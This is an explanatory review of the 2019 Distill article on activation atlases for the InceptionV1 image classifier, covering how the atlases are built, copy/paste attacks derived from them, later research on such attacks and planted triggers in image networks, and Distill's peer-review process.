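# Activation Atlases: the 2019 Distill article, its peer reviews and what became of the method

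## How an activation atlas is made and what the authors saw in it

An activation atlas is a browsable map of what one layer of an image-classifying neural network responds to. Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues introduced the technique in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published on March 6, 2019 in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. The work was a collaboration between Google and OpenAI in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. These networks learn from examples, so even the people who build them cannot directly see why they give one answer and not another. Carter and colleagues wanted a visual overview of a network's inner workings. They also used their maps to find ordinary pictures that mislead the classifier when pasted into a photo.

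### The network and the missing overview

All the maps in the article show a single network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, where it won the classification task (*Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014). The challenge, a yearly contest in recognizing objects in photographs, began in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). InceptionV1 learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet photos in 1,000 classes, some so narrow that "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog" are separate.

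InceptionV1 has 22 layers of learned computation, but researchers usually group most of them into nine larger blocks, from mixed3a to mixed5b, and call each block a layer. A layer contains hundreds of neurons. A neuron is a small detector that outputs one number, its activation, which is high when the detector's pattern is present. The network runs the same neurons at every position of a grid laid over the image. At mixed4c, the middle layer of the nine, the grid is 14 by 14 and there are 512 neurons, so one photo yields 196 lists of 512 numbers. Each list, called an activation vector, records how strongly every neuron in the layer fired at one position. After mixed5b, the network averages the vectors from all positions and turns the average into 1,000 scores, called logits, one per class. A final formula converts the logits into probabilities.

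Nobody can interpret 512 raw numbers by reading them, so the usual approach is feature visualization, which optimizes an image to produce a chosen activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the image strongly activates, for example, one neuron. A simpler alternative is to look up dataset examples, real images that already activate the neuron strongly, but these can be ambiguous. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out that a neuron that fires for a photo of a bird on a branch could be responding to the bird or to the branch. Optimization is supposed to separate what causes the neuron to fire from what merely tends to appear alongside it.

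Single neurons, however, turned out to be awkward to visualize. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show one in layer mixed4e that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Neurons mostly work in combinations, and Carter and colleagues compare them to letters. Written English is built from 26 letters, but a list of common words gives a far better idea of what the language can express. There are far too many combinations of neurons to try them all, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to look at.

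One answer is to use the combinations that real photos produce. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues visualized the activation vector at every position of a photo, making a grid of small pictures that show what the network detected where. But each grid covers only one photo. In 2014, Andrej Karpathy made a map that arranged whole photos by the similarity of their activations. It gave an overview, but the viewer had to guess from the photos what the network had detected in them. The atlas combines the two ideas by using feature visualizations instead of photos in a map like Karpathy's.

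### From a million photos to a grid of averages

Carter and colleagues run one million random photos from ImageNet's training set through the network up to the layer they want to map. From each photo they keep the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges, where the image border distorts the activations. Keeping every position in layer mixed4c would have produced 196 million vectors. They found that 100,000 were often enough, and *Simple Activation Atlas*, the code notebook they released so that others could make atlases, uses that many.

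The next step, dimensionality reduction, places the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones tend to lie close together. The authors use a method called UMAP. Roughly, it finds each vector's nearest neighbors in the original 512-dimensional space, then looks for an arrangement of points on a plane that keeps neighbors near one another. The notebook sets UMAP to consider 20 neighbors per vector and to measure closeness by angle, so two vectors with the same mix of activations count as similar even if one is much stronger. An older method, t-SNE, does a similar job. *Summit* (2019), which presents another visualization tool for InceptionV1, prefers UMAP because it better preserves the overall shape of the data. With either method, the directions on the map have no meaning of their own, and a gap between two distant regions may not reflect a proportionate gap in the original space.

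A million dots are too many to read, so the authors lay a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell. The notebook uses a 20 by 20 grid, with an average of 250 vectors per cell, and leaves cells with ten or fewer vectors blank.

Carter and colleagues raise an objection to this step themselves. A clustering algorithm such as k-means would group the vectors in the original space, and the center of each group would by definition lie close to vectors that the network really produces. Grid cells don't guarantee this, because the flattening can put distant vectors in the same cell. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering methods but rejected them because the resulting images were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". They also had a practical reason for using a grid, which can become finer as the viewer zooms in while everything stays in place. This would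 be harder with clusters. The practical reason is sound, but the first is an unmeasured judgement by eye, and a picture that looks clearer to a person doesn't necessarily represent the network more accurately. They left the choice between the two approaches as an open question.

### Turning an average into a picture

Each cell now holds one average vector, v, and feature visualization has to find an image whose own activation vector, h, resembles it. The usual way is to maximize the dot product h·v (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). The dot product grows when h turns toward v, but it also grows when h simply gets longer, so an image can score well by exciting many neurons at once, including ones that have little to do with v. Carter and colleagues therefore maximize

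(h·v)^(n+1) / (|h| |v|)^n

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. Since h·v divided by |h| |v| is the cosine of the angle between them, the expression equals the dot product times the cosine to the power n. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and shrinks as they move apart.

An example with two neurons shows the effect. Let v = (1, 0), so that only the first neuron should fire. An image with h = (2, 0) fires only the first neuron, while one with h = (2, 2) fires both equally. The dot product is 2 for both images, so it doesn't distinguish them. With n = 4, the value in the notebook, the first image still scores 2, because its cosine is 1. The second has a cosine of about 0.71, whose fourth power is 0.25, so it scores 0.5. Its activations would have to grow to h = (8, 8) to score 2.

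Optimizing this score alone tends to produce high-frequency noise that excites the neurons but doesn't look like anything recognizable, a common problem that Nguyen and colleagues describe. The authors counter it by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image during the optimization, so that a pattern raises the score only if it survives these changes. They also "whiten" the activations, which evens out how much the vectors vary in different directions. Whitening can improve the pictures, though the authors say they don't fully understand why.

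Each cell therefore shows a synthetic image for an average of many vectors, and perhaps no single photo ever produced that average.

### Labeling the cells

Each cell also carries the name of the class that it most supports. This requires attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector raised or lowered the logit of a class. For a class c, the method, which comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, is

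attribution = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The second factor is the gradient, which gives, for each neuron, the rate at which the logit would rise if that neuron fired slightly more. Multiplying each neuron's rate by its activation and adding the products gives the vector's estimated contribution to the logit.

The estimate is exact at mixed5b. Only an average and a weighted sum lie between that layer and the logits, so the contributions of all 49 positions, plus a constant for each class, add up to the logit. At earlier layers the estimate is only an approximation, because the formula treats everything after the chosen layer as linear, but the later layers contain thresholds and other nonlinearities. A rate that holds at one point need not hold all the way down to zero. Suppose a later neuron passes on only the part of an activation above 3. An activation of 5 gives an output of 2, and the rate at that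 point is 1. The formula therefore gives a contribution of 5, although removing the activation would lower the output by only 2.

The same vector can also support a class in one photo and not in another, depending on its surroundings. The label on a cell averages over these differences. In early layers, where a texture is weak evidence of what the object is, the averages are tiny, and Carter and colleagues call the top classes there "fairly arbitrary".

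### What the maps showed

The article's main walkthrough covers mixed4c. The top left of the map shows eyes, noses and fur that could belong to many mammals. Below them are fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then ground with no animal on it, where the labels include "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant". Next come beaches and water, where the labels name sea animals such as "starfish" although the pictures show no animals. Lake and ocean are not yet distinct, so "hippopotamus" appears among the "stingray" labels. On the other side of the map are text detectors, which support "menu" and "book jacket", and above those is a region of people. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the labels there are things people wear or use, like "bow tie" and "flute". The skin color in these pictures is uniform, which the authors suspect reflects the training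 photos. Round fruit has its own region, sorted mostly by color.

The authors also traced paths across the map. Along one, the fruit changes in size and number, and along another, a single person becomes a crowd. In the plant region they found a path from sharp to blurred foliage and speculated that blur could help the network judge size, because close-ups of insects have blurrier backgrounds than photos of monkeys. They caution that they drew these paths on the finished flat map, and that a smooth path there need not be smooth in the original space. A path from one person to a crowd is therefore weak evidence that the network has anything like a scale for counting people.

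"Activation Atlases" describes concepts becoming gradually more refined from one layer to the next. For the class "cabbage", mixed3b has only vague textures, mixed4c has leaves that could belong to any plant, and mixed5b has leaves curling into a ball. In mixed4c, sand and water are separate regions that both count as evidence for "sandbar", and by mixed5b they appear together in one picture. Carter and colleagues read this as a new concept forming out of two old ones. They may well be right, but at least part of the effect could have a more ordinary explanation. Each position in mixed5b covers a larger part of the photo, so it will more often include both sand and water. Averaging vectors from sand with vectors from water in the same cell could also produce a mixed picture.

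The most detailed case is "fireboat". The authors faded out every cell of the mixed4d atlas that contributed little to that class, which left mainly a cluster of windows, one of cranes and one of water. They sum this up as an equation: windows plus crane plus water equals fireboat. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and at this layer the two classes differ largely in their background, which is water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars. This account is plausible and easy to check against photos of fireboats, but it rests on looking at the map and on approximate attributions. The authors did not erase the cranes from some photos to see whether the fireboat score fell.

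Activation Atlases openly says of its fireboat and streetcar comparison that the authors "cherry-picked these examples for brevity", and it includes an interactive version in which readers can look up other classes and layers. The article's examples show that an atlas can contain readable structure, but they don't show how much of a typical atlas is this readable.

### Atlases for one class or for two

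Fading out irrelevant cells leaves the relevant ones scattered over a large map, so a class activation atlas drops the irrelevant vectors and computes a new layout for the rest. The authors generally got better results for this layout with t-SNE than with UMAP, which they attributed to the sparser data.

The result depends on which vectors count as relevant. One rule keeps a vector only if it supports the chosen class more than any other. This misses some real associations. For example, fish often appear in photos of snorkelers, but a fish-like vector probably supports some kind of fish more than it supports "snorkel". The other rule keeps any vector that strongly supports the class, even if it supports another class more.

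The atlas for "snorkel" shows ocean, underwater scenes and colorful masks. Carter (2019), in a Google blog post also called *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, gives more examples. The "red fox" atlas shows pointy ears and white snouts, but also woods and snow. The atlas for "ibex", a wild goat, shows rocky hillsides as well as horns. The "artichoke" atlas includes purple flowers, presumably because the plant has them. In each case the atlas suggests that things around the object count toward the class.

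To compare two classes, the authors set each vector's horizontal position by the difference between its attributions to the two classes and use t-SNE only for the vertical position. The horizontal position therefore has a definite meaning, unlike in the other maps. In the map for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", clear tubes appear on the snorkel side and something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba side. The authors used oddities like that metal object to find pictures that might mislead the model.

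### The limits the authors stated

An atlas can only show activations that its sample of photos produced. The authors drew on the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned there, and a pattern that arises only in unusual photos would be missing from the map. The layout is also very sensitive to the settings of UMAP or t-SNE, and can change with the choice between them. Grid size matters too, like bar width in a histogram, because a cell that is too large can average an important feature away. In the tour of mixed4c, these settings are unlikely to affect the finding that the network has detectors for text and water, but they might affect which regions border each other.

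Activation vectors are sums of parts that recur in different combinations. A deeper limit of the atlas is that it shows the combinations but not the parts, so it gives little help in thinking about combinations missing from the sample. Carter and colleagues "vaguely suspect" that matrix factorization, a family of methods for breaking vectors into a few recurring components, could help, but they hadn't worked out a solution.

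Similar features also appear in unrelated places on the atlases of different layers, so a viewer has to match them by eye. The authors relied on such matching when they described animals and people becoming more separate from mixed4a to mixed4b. Atlases of different networks have the same problem, so someone who changes a model slightly and draws a new atlas can learn almost nothing by comparing it with the old one. Partly for this reason, the authors judged atlases in their 2019 form inadequate for helping researchers improve their models.

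## The test of pictures that mislead the classifier

A map can look meaningful and still be wrong about the network. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues therefore used maps that compare two classes to predict the classifier's mistakes. They looked for a cell that seemed to support one class for a bad reason, pasted an ordinary picture resembling that cell into a photo of the other class, and checked the classifier's answer. This test is the strongest evidence in the article because its predictions can be wrong.

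### Three comparisons

On the map for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a round metallic object on the scuba side also strongly supported the class "steam locomotive". The authors guessed that the network recognizes a diver's air tank with the detectors it uses for locomotives. They pasted a picture resembling the object into a photo of a snorkeler to see how the scores would change.

The map for "grey whale" and "great white shark" showed something like a baseball on the shark side. In mixed5b, the last layer, the same detector supports many kinds of ball, "baseball" most strongly. A small baseball pasted into a photo of a grey whale changed the top answer to "great white shark". A larger one changed it to "baseball". Only the small baseball reveals an odd mistake, since "baseball" is arguably the right label for a photo dominated by one.

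Much of the map for "frying pan" and "wok" was unsurprising. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing activation atlases*, notes that woks look rounder and deeper, for example. But the wok side also had noodles. Pasting noodles into a photo of a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score, though by less than the patches in the other two examples had lowered the scores for the original classes. Carter and colleagues thought this made sense, because the noodles lay nearer the middle of the map, where the two classes' attributions differ less. If that pattern held generally, researchers could use the map to predict roughly how much a patch would change the score, as well as which class it favors, but three examples are too few to tell.

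### A shared look or a correlation

The authors explain the baseball and the noodles differently. They call the baseball detector a "multi-use" feature, meaning that it responds to different things that look alike, in this case the red stitching on a white ball and the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark. Their other example of a multi-use feature is the locomotive. They suspect the noodles work through correlation, because more training photos of woks than of frying pans contain noodles. OpenAI found this case particularly interesting because noodles are correlated with the right answer but don't make a pan a wok, and errors of fairness and bias can have the same structure.

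The difference affects how the classifier could be fixed. More training photos of noodles in frying pans should weaken the second error. Sharks and baseballs presumably don't appear together in photos, so to fix the first error the network would have to learn to tell stitching from teeth. The article doesn't report how many of ImageNet's photos of woks and frying pans contain noodles, which would have been a direct check on the correlation.

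Multi-use features are easy to confuse with what researchers now call polysemantic neurons. A multi-use feature, by definition, responds to something its uses share, whereas Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, use "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Their example is again the mixed4e neuron for animal faces and cars. Feature visualization produces a cat's eyes and whiskers as well as shiny car fronts, so they conclude that the neuron isn't responding to something the two share, such as a resemblance between headlights and a cat's eyes.

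Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text from the internet. They made the same distinction, and added that a neuron responding to a shared look isn't really polysemantic. They also found neurons that may fall in between, which they called "conjoined". One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which overlap in spelling but lead to quite different content. They couldn't rule out coincidence.

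The baseball detector may respond to any red marks on white, or it may respond separately to baseballs and to sharks' mouths. A pasted baseball would raise the shark score in either case, so the higher score doesn't show which explanation is right. The "detector" could also be a combination of neurons, because the atlas shows averages of activation vectors.

### A thousand photos for each comparison

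Carter and colleagues then ran a larger test with ten patches for each comparison, including the one from the worked example, on 1,000 training photos of the class they wanted to flip. About 2 in 5 photos changed to the target class. When they also chose the best size and the best of the four corners, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. An attacker who can try several placements might expect the higher rate, but the lower one is a fairer measure of a patch's own effect.

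OpenAI also reports that noodles in the corner fooled the model 45% of the time, and that some patches based on multi-use features succeeded up to 93% of the time. Since the overall rate was about 40%, other patches must have done much worse.

A patch also covers part of the photo, so a whale might lose its label just because the patch hides it. To check this, the authors compared each attack with a patch of random noise that hides just as much. This is the right control, but the article's text doesn't give the success rate of the noise patches.

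The comparison with noise is weak evidence that anyone needed an atlas to find these pictures. A recognizable object might well influence a classifier more than noise does, however it was chosen. The article's text reports no comparison with pictures that people chose without an atlas, either at random or by common sense. The baseball is better evidence than the noodles that the authors learned something new from the atlas, because plenty of people would guess that noodles suggest a wok but hardly anyone would guess that a baseball suggests a shark.

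The photos whose labels changed show that the authors correctly predicted the network's behavior, but their explanation, that a shared detector causes the mistake, remains a good guess. Researchers could test it by removing the detector's direction from the activation vectors and checking whether adding a baseball still changes the network's label from whale to shark. The article's text reports no such experiment.

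The authors tested only InceptionV1, on photos from its training set. Classifiers tend to be more confident about their training photos, which may have made the test harder, but the rate on new photos is unknown. The authors also say that some comparisons between classes reveal no such patches and that some icons don't work when pasted. The figure of 2 in 5 therefore comes from three comparisons that they had reason to pursue, and a random pair of classes would probably give a lower rate.

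"Activation Atlases" concedes that adversarial patches, small images computed by optimization to change a classifier's answer, are "far more effective, working much more reliably". It replies that people devised the baseball and noodle patches from an understanding of the model. This is a fair reply if the aim is to check that understanding, because someone can make an adversarial patch that works perfectly without knowing why it works. But the article also says that a different approach would probably be better for finding such pictures systematically, and later work has mostly taken other approaches.

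### Written labels

Some of the same people soon found a simpler way to mislead a newer model. CLIP can read text in images, and Goh and colleagues found that a word written on an object can make the model classify the object by the word instead. They overlaid a short text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet validation photos and counted a success when the model's top answer changed to the intended class. "Trash" changed the answer to "waste container" for 95.4% of photos, "shark" to "great white shark" for 62.2%, "meow" to "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, and a string of dollar signs to "piggy bank" for 36.4%. Each text changed about 7 or 8% of the pixels. Without any added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photos correctly.

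The researchers found the "trash", "meow" and dollar-sign attacks by searching CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to text. They found "shark" by trying short class names until some worked. The dollar signs exploit a finance neuron that also responds to piggy banks. OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, notes that an attacker needs only pen and paper.

Carter made activation atlases of CLIP for this project, but they don't appear to have played a part in finding the attacks. In their contributor notes, Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, with first observing that the model was learning to read, and with proposing the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images.

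### Copy/paste attacks without an atlas

Pasting one natural image into another to cause a mistake is now called a copy/paste attack. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to look for such attacks on a network called ResNet50. They adjusted the generator's internal values until it drew a patch that made the network more likely to classify photos of one class as another. Patches optimized pixel by pixel tend to look like noise, whereas the generator's patches often contained something a person could describe.

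The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained colored circles. The researchers tried a traffic light instead, and in one photo the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". For most of their attacks they allowed themselves up to ten natural pictures, and they showed the six photos out of 50 where confidence in the target class rose most. These examples show that the idea can work, but they don't provide an overall success rate to compare with the atlas article's 2 in 5.

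Casper and colleagues also tried a feature-visualization method inspired by the atlas article. They found no evidence that it suggested useful pictures for making the classifier mistake Indian elephants for African elephants. The two classes share many features, so visualizing what supports the target class mostly doesn't show how they differ. This is a reasonable criticism of feature visualization for a single class, but a weaker one of atlases, because the two-class maps are built around that difference and Casper and colleagues didn't make one.

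A year later, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. For each pair of classes, their method, SNAFUE, makes ten synthetic patches with a generator and records the activations they produce in a late layer of the network. It then searches 265,457 natural images for the 300 with the most similar activations, leaving out any for which the target class is among the network's top ten guesses. It pastes those 300 into photos and keeps the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target class.

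They first tried to reproduce all nine successful copy/paste attacks they knew of on ImageNet classifiers, three of them from the atlas article. SNAFUE found working pictures for all nine, in most cases with features like those in the original attacks. It targeted ResNet18, a different network from InceptionV1. This is good evidence that the weaknesses in the atlas article weren't peculiar to one model and that they can be found without an atlas.

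The larger search paired every ImageNet class with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 pictures it produced, 6.9% fooled the classifier on at least half of the photos they were tested on. As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces of photos of the target class, screened in the same way, and 10.4% of those did so. Well-chosen unrelated objects therefore did somewhat worse than pieces of the target. The atlas article had no control of this kind, and it would have been useful to know how often pasting a piece of a real shark into a photo of a whale makes the classifier label it a shark.

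Results were much worse for classes that have little in common. When Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one picture in 1,000 succeeded on at least half of the photos. The atlas article's three comparisons are all between similar classes, which probably improved its results.

The failures SNAFUE found fall into two groups, much like the noodles and the baseball. Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope makes the network classify it as a carton, which the researchers blame on biased training data, presumably because cats like to sit in boxes. Adding black and white birds makes the network more likely to answer "killer whale", which they attribute to how it represents the birds and the whales. As in the atlas article, the researchers reached these explanations by looking at the pictures. In related work, *Adversarial Doodles*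 (2023) presents shapes that still fool a classifier when people copy them by hand.

### Planting mistakes to compare the tools

Nobody knows in advance the right explanation for a natural mistake, so Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted the mistakes themselves. They trained a ResNet50 to respond wrongly to 12 triggers, known as trojans. A smiley-face patch, for instance, made it classify images as "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases, and a fork occurring naturally in a photo made it choose "cicada" in 30.8%. Other triggers changed the style of the whole image.

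They then gave 1,000 people pictures from nine tools that synthesize or search for features, and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time, and none worked for the style triggers. The best were SNAFUE and two methods that make patches with a generator. In a later competition on the benchmark, which ended in March 2024, a refined version of such a generator set a new record, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

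Activation atlases were not among the nine tools, so the benchmark has no score for them. Visualizing inner neurons did poorly, and Casper and colleagues think this is partly because networks usually recognize a feature through a pattern across many neurons. Atlases visualize such patterns, so they might do better. But an atlas made from photos without smiley faces would have little chance of revealing the smiley-face trigger. Casper and colleagues raise this objection to every tool that depends on a dataset.

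### Newer ways to find such failures

Recent methods can look for similar mistakes with less access to the network. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a method that needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not a map of its activations. The method repeatedly refines a text description based on how strongly the classifier responds, and people then inspect the words and the images generated from them. For the class "baseball player", it found general outdoor-sports scenery, which leads to confusion with soccer. This resembles the noodle problem. For "horizontal bar", it found straight edges on unrelated objects, which resembles the baseball problem. These are selected examples, and a person still has to interpret them.

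The atlas article offered the link to the training photos only as a suspicion. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) presents a way to investigate such links by tracing a mistake back to particular regions of particular training images. In one experiment, the researchers added a red square to training photos of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. The square isn't in those test photos, so examining them can't reveal the cause, but the method pointed to the square in the training photos. When the researchers put the square in more of the training photos, accuracy on sheep fell and the method gave the square more weight. A planted square in a two-class task is a much easier target than noodles among 1,000 classes, but the same approach could test whether training photos of noodle-filled woks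 are behind the frying-pan mistake.

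## What the journal's peer review examined

Distill was a peer-reviewed journal, so other researchers assessed the maps and the test of pasted pictures before the article came out. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* lists three reviews, two anonymous and one signed by David Bau. Phillip Isola stepped in as acting editor. Both men knew the subject, and the article cites work by each of them on networks that generate images. Bau's was about visualizing and understanding what happens inside those networks.

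The authors credit the reviewers with "significantly improving our paper" but don't describe the improvements. The article lists the reviews without their text, so it doesn't show what the reviewers objected to or how the authors replied. The journal's rules set out who was supposed to run the review and what the reviewers were supposed to look for.

### Why the article had an outside editor

*Distill*, a launch announcement from the startup investor Y Combinator, names Olah and Carter, two of the article's authors, as the journal's founding editors. An editor at Distill decides whether a submission is worth reviewing, chooses the reviewers and accepts or rejects the article, so an author who was also the editor could pick friendly reviewers.

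Distill's publication policy bars editors from taking part in the review of any paper they wrote or can't judge objectively. An acting editor from the research community, "at arm's length to the authors", takes over for that one article, and the journal names that editor if it publishes the article. Editors must also disclose any earlier relationship with an author.

The rule has a weakness, because Distill's editors choose the acting editor. Carter and Olah's fellow editors could therefore have chosen the person who judged their work. Before August 2018, the journal had found independent editors through its steering committee, a group of outside advisers. Distill (2018) announced the new procedure in an editorial update that month, because conflicts of interest had proved common and the editors didn't want to keep bothering the committee. The change was convenient, but it probably made the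 process a little less independent. The atlas article appeared less than seven months later. The new policy didn't automatically cover articles already submitted, so Isola may have been appointed under either procedure.

The editors blamed the conflicts on how small their community was. Distill had published only 12 papers by then, and few people had both the scientific and the design skills for its kind of article. The atlas article's acknowledgments show how closely connected this community was. Arvind Satyanarayan, who gave feedback on the work during its development, had joined Distill's editors in 2018 and had written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with four of the five atlas authors. Sam Greydanus, who gave "substantial editing help", later drafted the journal's farewell essay with Olah and two others. These ties didn't break the rules, which cover the formal review and not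 advice on a draft, but they gave the journal a real reason to use an outside editor.

### Reviews in public

Distill ran its reviews on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Authors put their article in a repository, a project folder that records every change, and could keep it private during the review. Reviewers and editors commented in "issues", GitHub's name for a project's discussion threads. When Distill published an article, it made the repository public, including the reviews.

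An editor at Distill first spent roughly one to four weeks deciding whether a submission suited the journal. Peer review then took about one to three months, depending heavily on how quickly the authors responded. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, advises prospective authors to expect review to take about twice as long as at a conference. After publication, readers could raise problems as GitHub issues, and the journal could display a serious one in the article's margin if the author didn't address it.

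Distill's peer review was more open than most journals'. In their 2018 update, the editors point to an article by Gabriel Goh on momentum, a technique for speeding up optimization, which readers can follow from its early drafts through the exchange with reviewers to later corrections. But authors decided whether to share the reviews of unpublished work, so an outsider can't compare accepted articles with rejected ones to judge how strict the journal was.

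### The reviewers' questions

Distill gave its reviewers a worksheet with 11 questions to score from 1 to 5. One is about the significance of the contribution relative to the article's length. Five are about communication: the article's structure, its writing, the style of its diagrams, their impact, and its readability given the difficulty of the topic. The other five are about scientific integrity: whether the claims are well supported, whether the article examines its limitations, how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results, whether it cites relevant work, and whether it shows intellectual honesty overall.

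Reviewers therefore answer as many questions about communication as about scientific integrity. This suits a journal founded to improve explanations and an article whose main product is a new kind of picture. However, a good score for the diagrams would not be evidence that they accurately show how the network works.

The worksheet also welcomes "thoughtful conjecture as long as it is clearly presented as such". The atlas article contains a good deal of conjecture, including a suspected link between noodles and woks in the training photos. The authors could therefore leave such questions open without losing marks for honesty. This policy seems sensible for early research, but it means that publication in Distill doesn't show that the article's conjectures are correct.

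Reviewers were asked to rate how easy the work would be to replicate, not to try replicating it. The worksheet lists precise explanations, interactive diagrams, notebooks and open-source code as examples of what helps, and the atlas article has most of these. Its authors say that making an atlas takes between several minutes and several hours, so a reviewer could have made one without much trouble. But a reviewer could also have given the highest score without running anything, so the article's passing review is little evidence for the patches' success rate of about 2 in 5.

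Distill's editors hoped that notebooks would make it convenient, not just possible, to check a result, an idea they called "active reproducibility". By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks that came with its articles, or about 3% of those who had viewed an article with a notebook link. Opening a notebook is much easier than rerunning an experiment, and these figures predate the atlas article. Rerunning the atlas article's code also would not show whether its explanation of the classifier's mistakes was correct.

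Carter, Olah and Schubert are among those credited in the worksheet for feedback, so three of the five atlas authors helped shape the journal's standards for articles like their own. The questions look reasonable, and the ones about limitations and honesty are stricter than an author seeking an easy review would want. Still, the worksheet reflects a view of good research that the authors already shared. A reviewer who doubted that feature visualizations are a reliable guide to a network could raise that under "well supported", but no question addresses it directly.

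### The editors' own doubts

Distill originally mentored its authors as well as reviewing their work. Most researchers lacked the design skills for the articles it wanted, so its volunteer editors spent 20 to 80 hours on a single article, helping with diagrams and writing. They then had to decide whether to accept articles they had helped make. According to the 2018 update, editors were overworked, and some authors found the review slow and indecisive. The journal ended its mentorship policy as part of the same reform.

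The reform didn't solve the problem. On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite, and the journal no longer takes submissions. Several volunteers had burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals and standards they couldn't sustain, and admitted that their review process had become much slower and more like an ordinary journal's. They weren't sure it was still worth authors' time.

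The editors also wrote about the journal publishing their own articles, which include the atlas article. In 2018 they had expected conflicts of interest to become less of a problem as the team grew. Three years later, critics were still citing these articles as a sign of "a kind of corruption", in which the journal promoted the people who ran it. The editors had held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would find valuable.

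In their defence, they argue that few people want to make this kind of article, so it is natural that some of those who do also edit the journal. They add that some authors became editors only after publishing in it, and that each editor's article took immense effort to try something new in scientific publishing. Based on the large readership and the friendly comments they received, they suspect that many more readers are happy but silent than are critical.

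These are good reasons to want such articles to exist, but they don't show whether the review was independent. Readers can enjoy an article and learn from it without being able to tell whether a reviewer let a weak claim through. The editors partly accepted this. They reasoned that if a journal makes useful work look corrupt, the journal may be the wrong structure, and authors would do better to publish on their own websites. Self-publishing would avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, but the articles would no longer have an outside editor.

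The editors also had doubts about journal peer review in general. They granted that it can protect against errors and results that don't replicate, but they were unsure how well it catches errors. Most papers interest only a handful of specialists, often the same people journals ask to review them. The editors thought reviewers' effort would be better spent on important or controversial papers. When Distill organized public discussions of particular papers, the editors saw reviewers work far harder, because the reviewers felt that the paper mattered and that others would value their comments as scientific contributions.

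For everything else, the editors put more faith in informal feedback from colleagues, which they considered faster and often more constructive. The atlas article had both kinds of review. Four colleagues commented on it during its development, including Alexander Mordvintsev, who had helped create the feature-visualization methods it uses. Such colleagues are well placed to spot a technical mistake or a confusing diagram, but they are less likely to question an assumption they share with the authors, such as how much a feature visualization reveals about what a network has learned.

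## What later research tested, reused and replaced

Researchers outside this small group later questioned how much a feature visualization reveals. Others applied the atlas, largely unchanged, to new problems.

### New uses of the atlas

The most direct reuse came within months. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, compared two networks that recognize handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in the layer they mapped and the other with 2,048. Both classified 99.0% of test images correctly, but their atlases differed. Each digit formed a cluster on the narrow network's atlas, while the wide network's clusters had finer subdivisions, such as 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. When they trained networks on small color photos, the wide network's atlas separated cars by color and horses by the direction they faced.

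Atlases of different networks are usually hard to compare, but Gilboa and Gur-Ari only had to see whether known classes split into smaller groups, which didn't require matching up regions.

They then tested the idea without visualizations. If a wide layer keeps details that its own task doesn't require, it should be easier to reuse for another task. They trained networks to judge how far a digit had moved sideways, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer to recognize the digit. Width made almost no difference to the first task, but the wider networks did much better on the second. Part of the gain may be due to a bottleneck, since some of the layers had fewer neurons than the image had pixels. Still, this is a good way to use an atlas, because they took a hypothesis from the map and supported it with a measurement that didn't depend on the map.

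In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) changed the map so that each point represents a neuron. To avoid depending on a sample of photos, they generated synthetic images that strongly activate each neuron. They ran these images through the network and recorded the average response of every neuron in the layer. They counted two neurons as similar if their images produced similar patterns of response, then used UMAP to lay the neurons out in what they called a "representation atlas".

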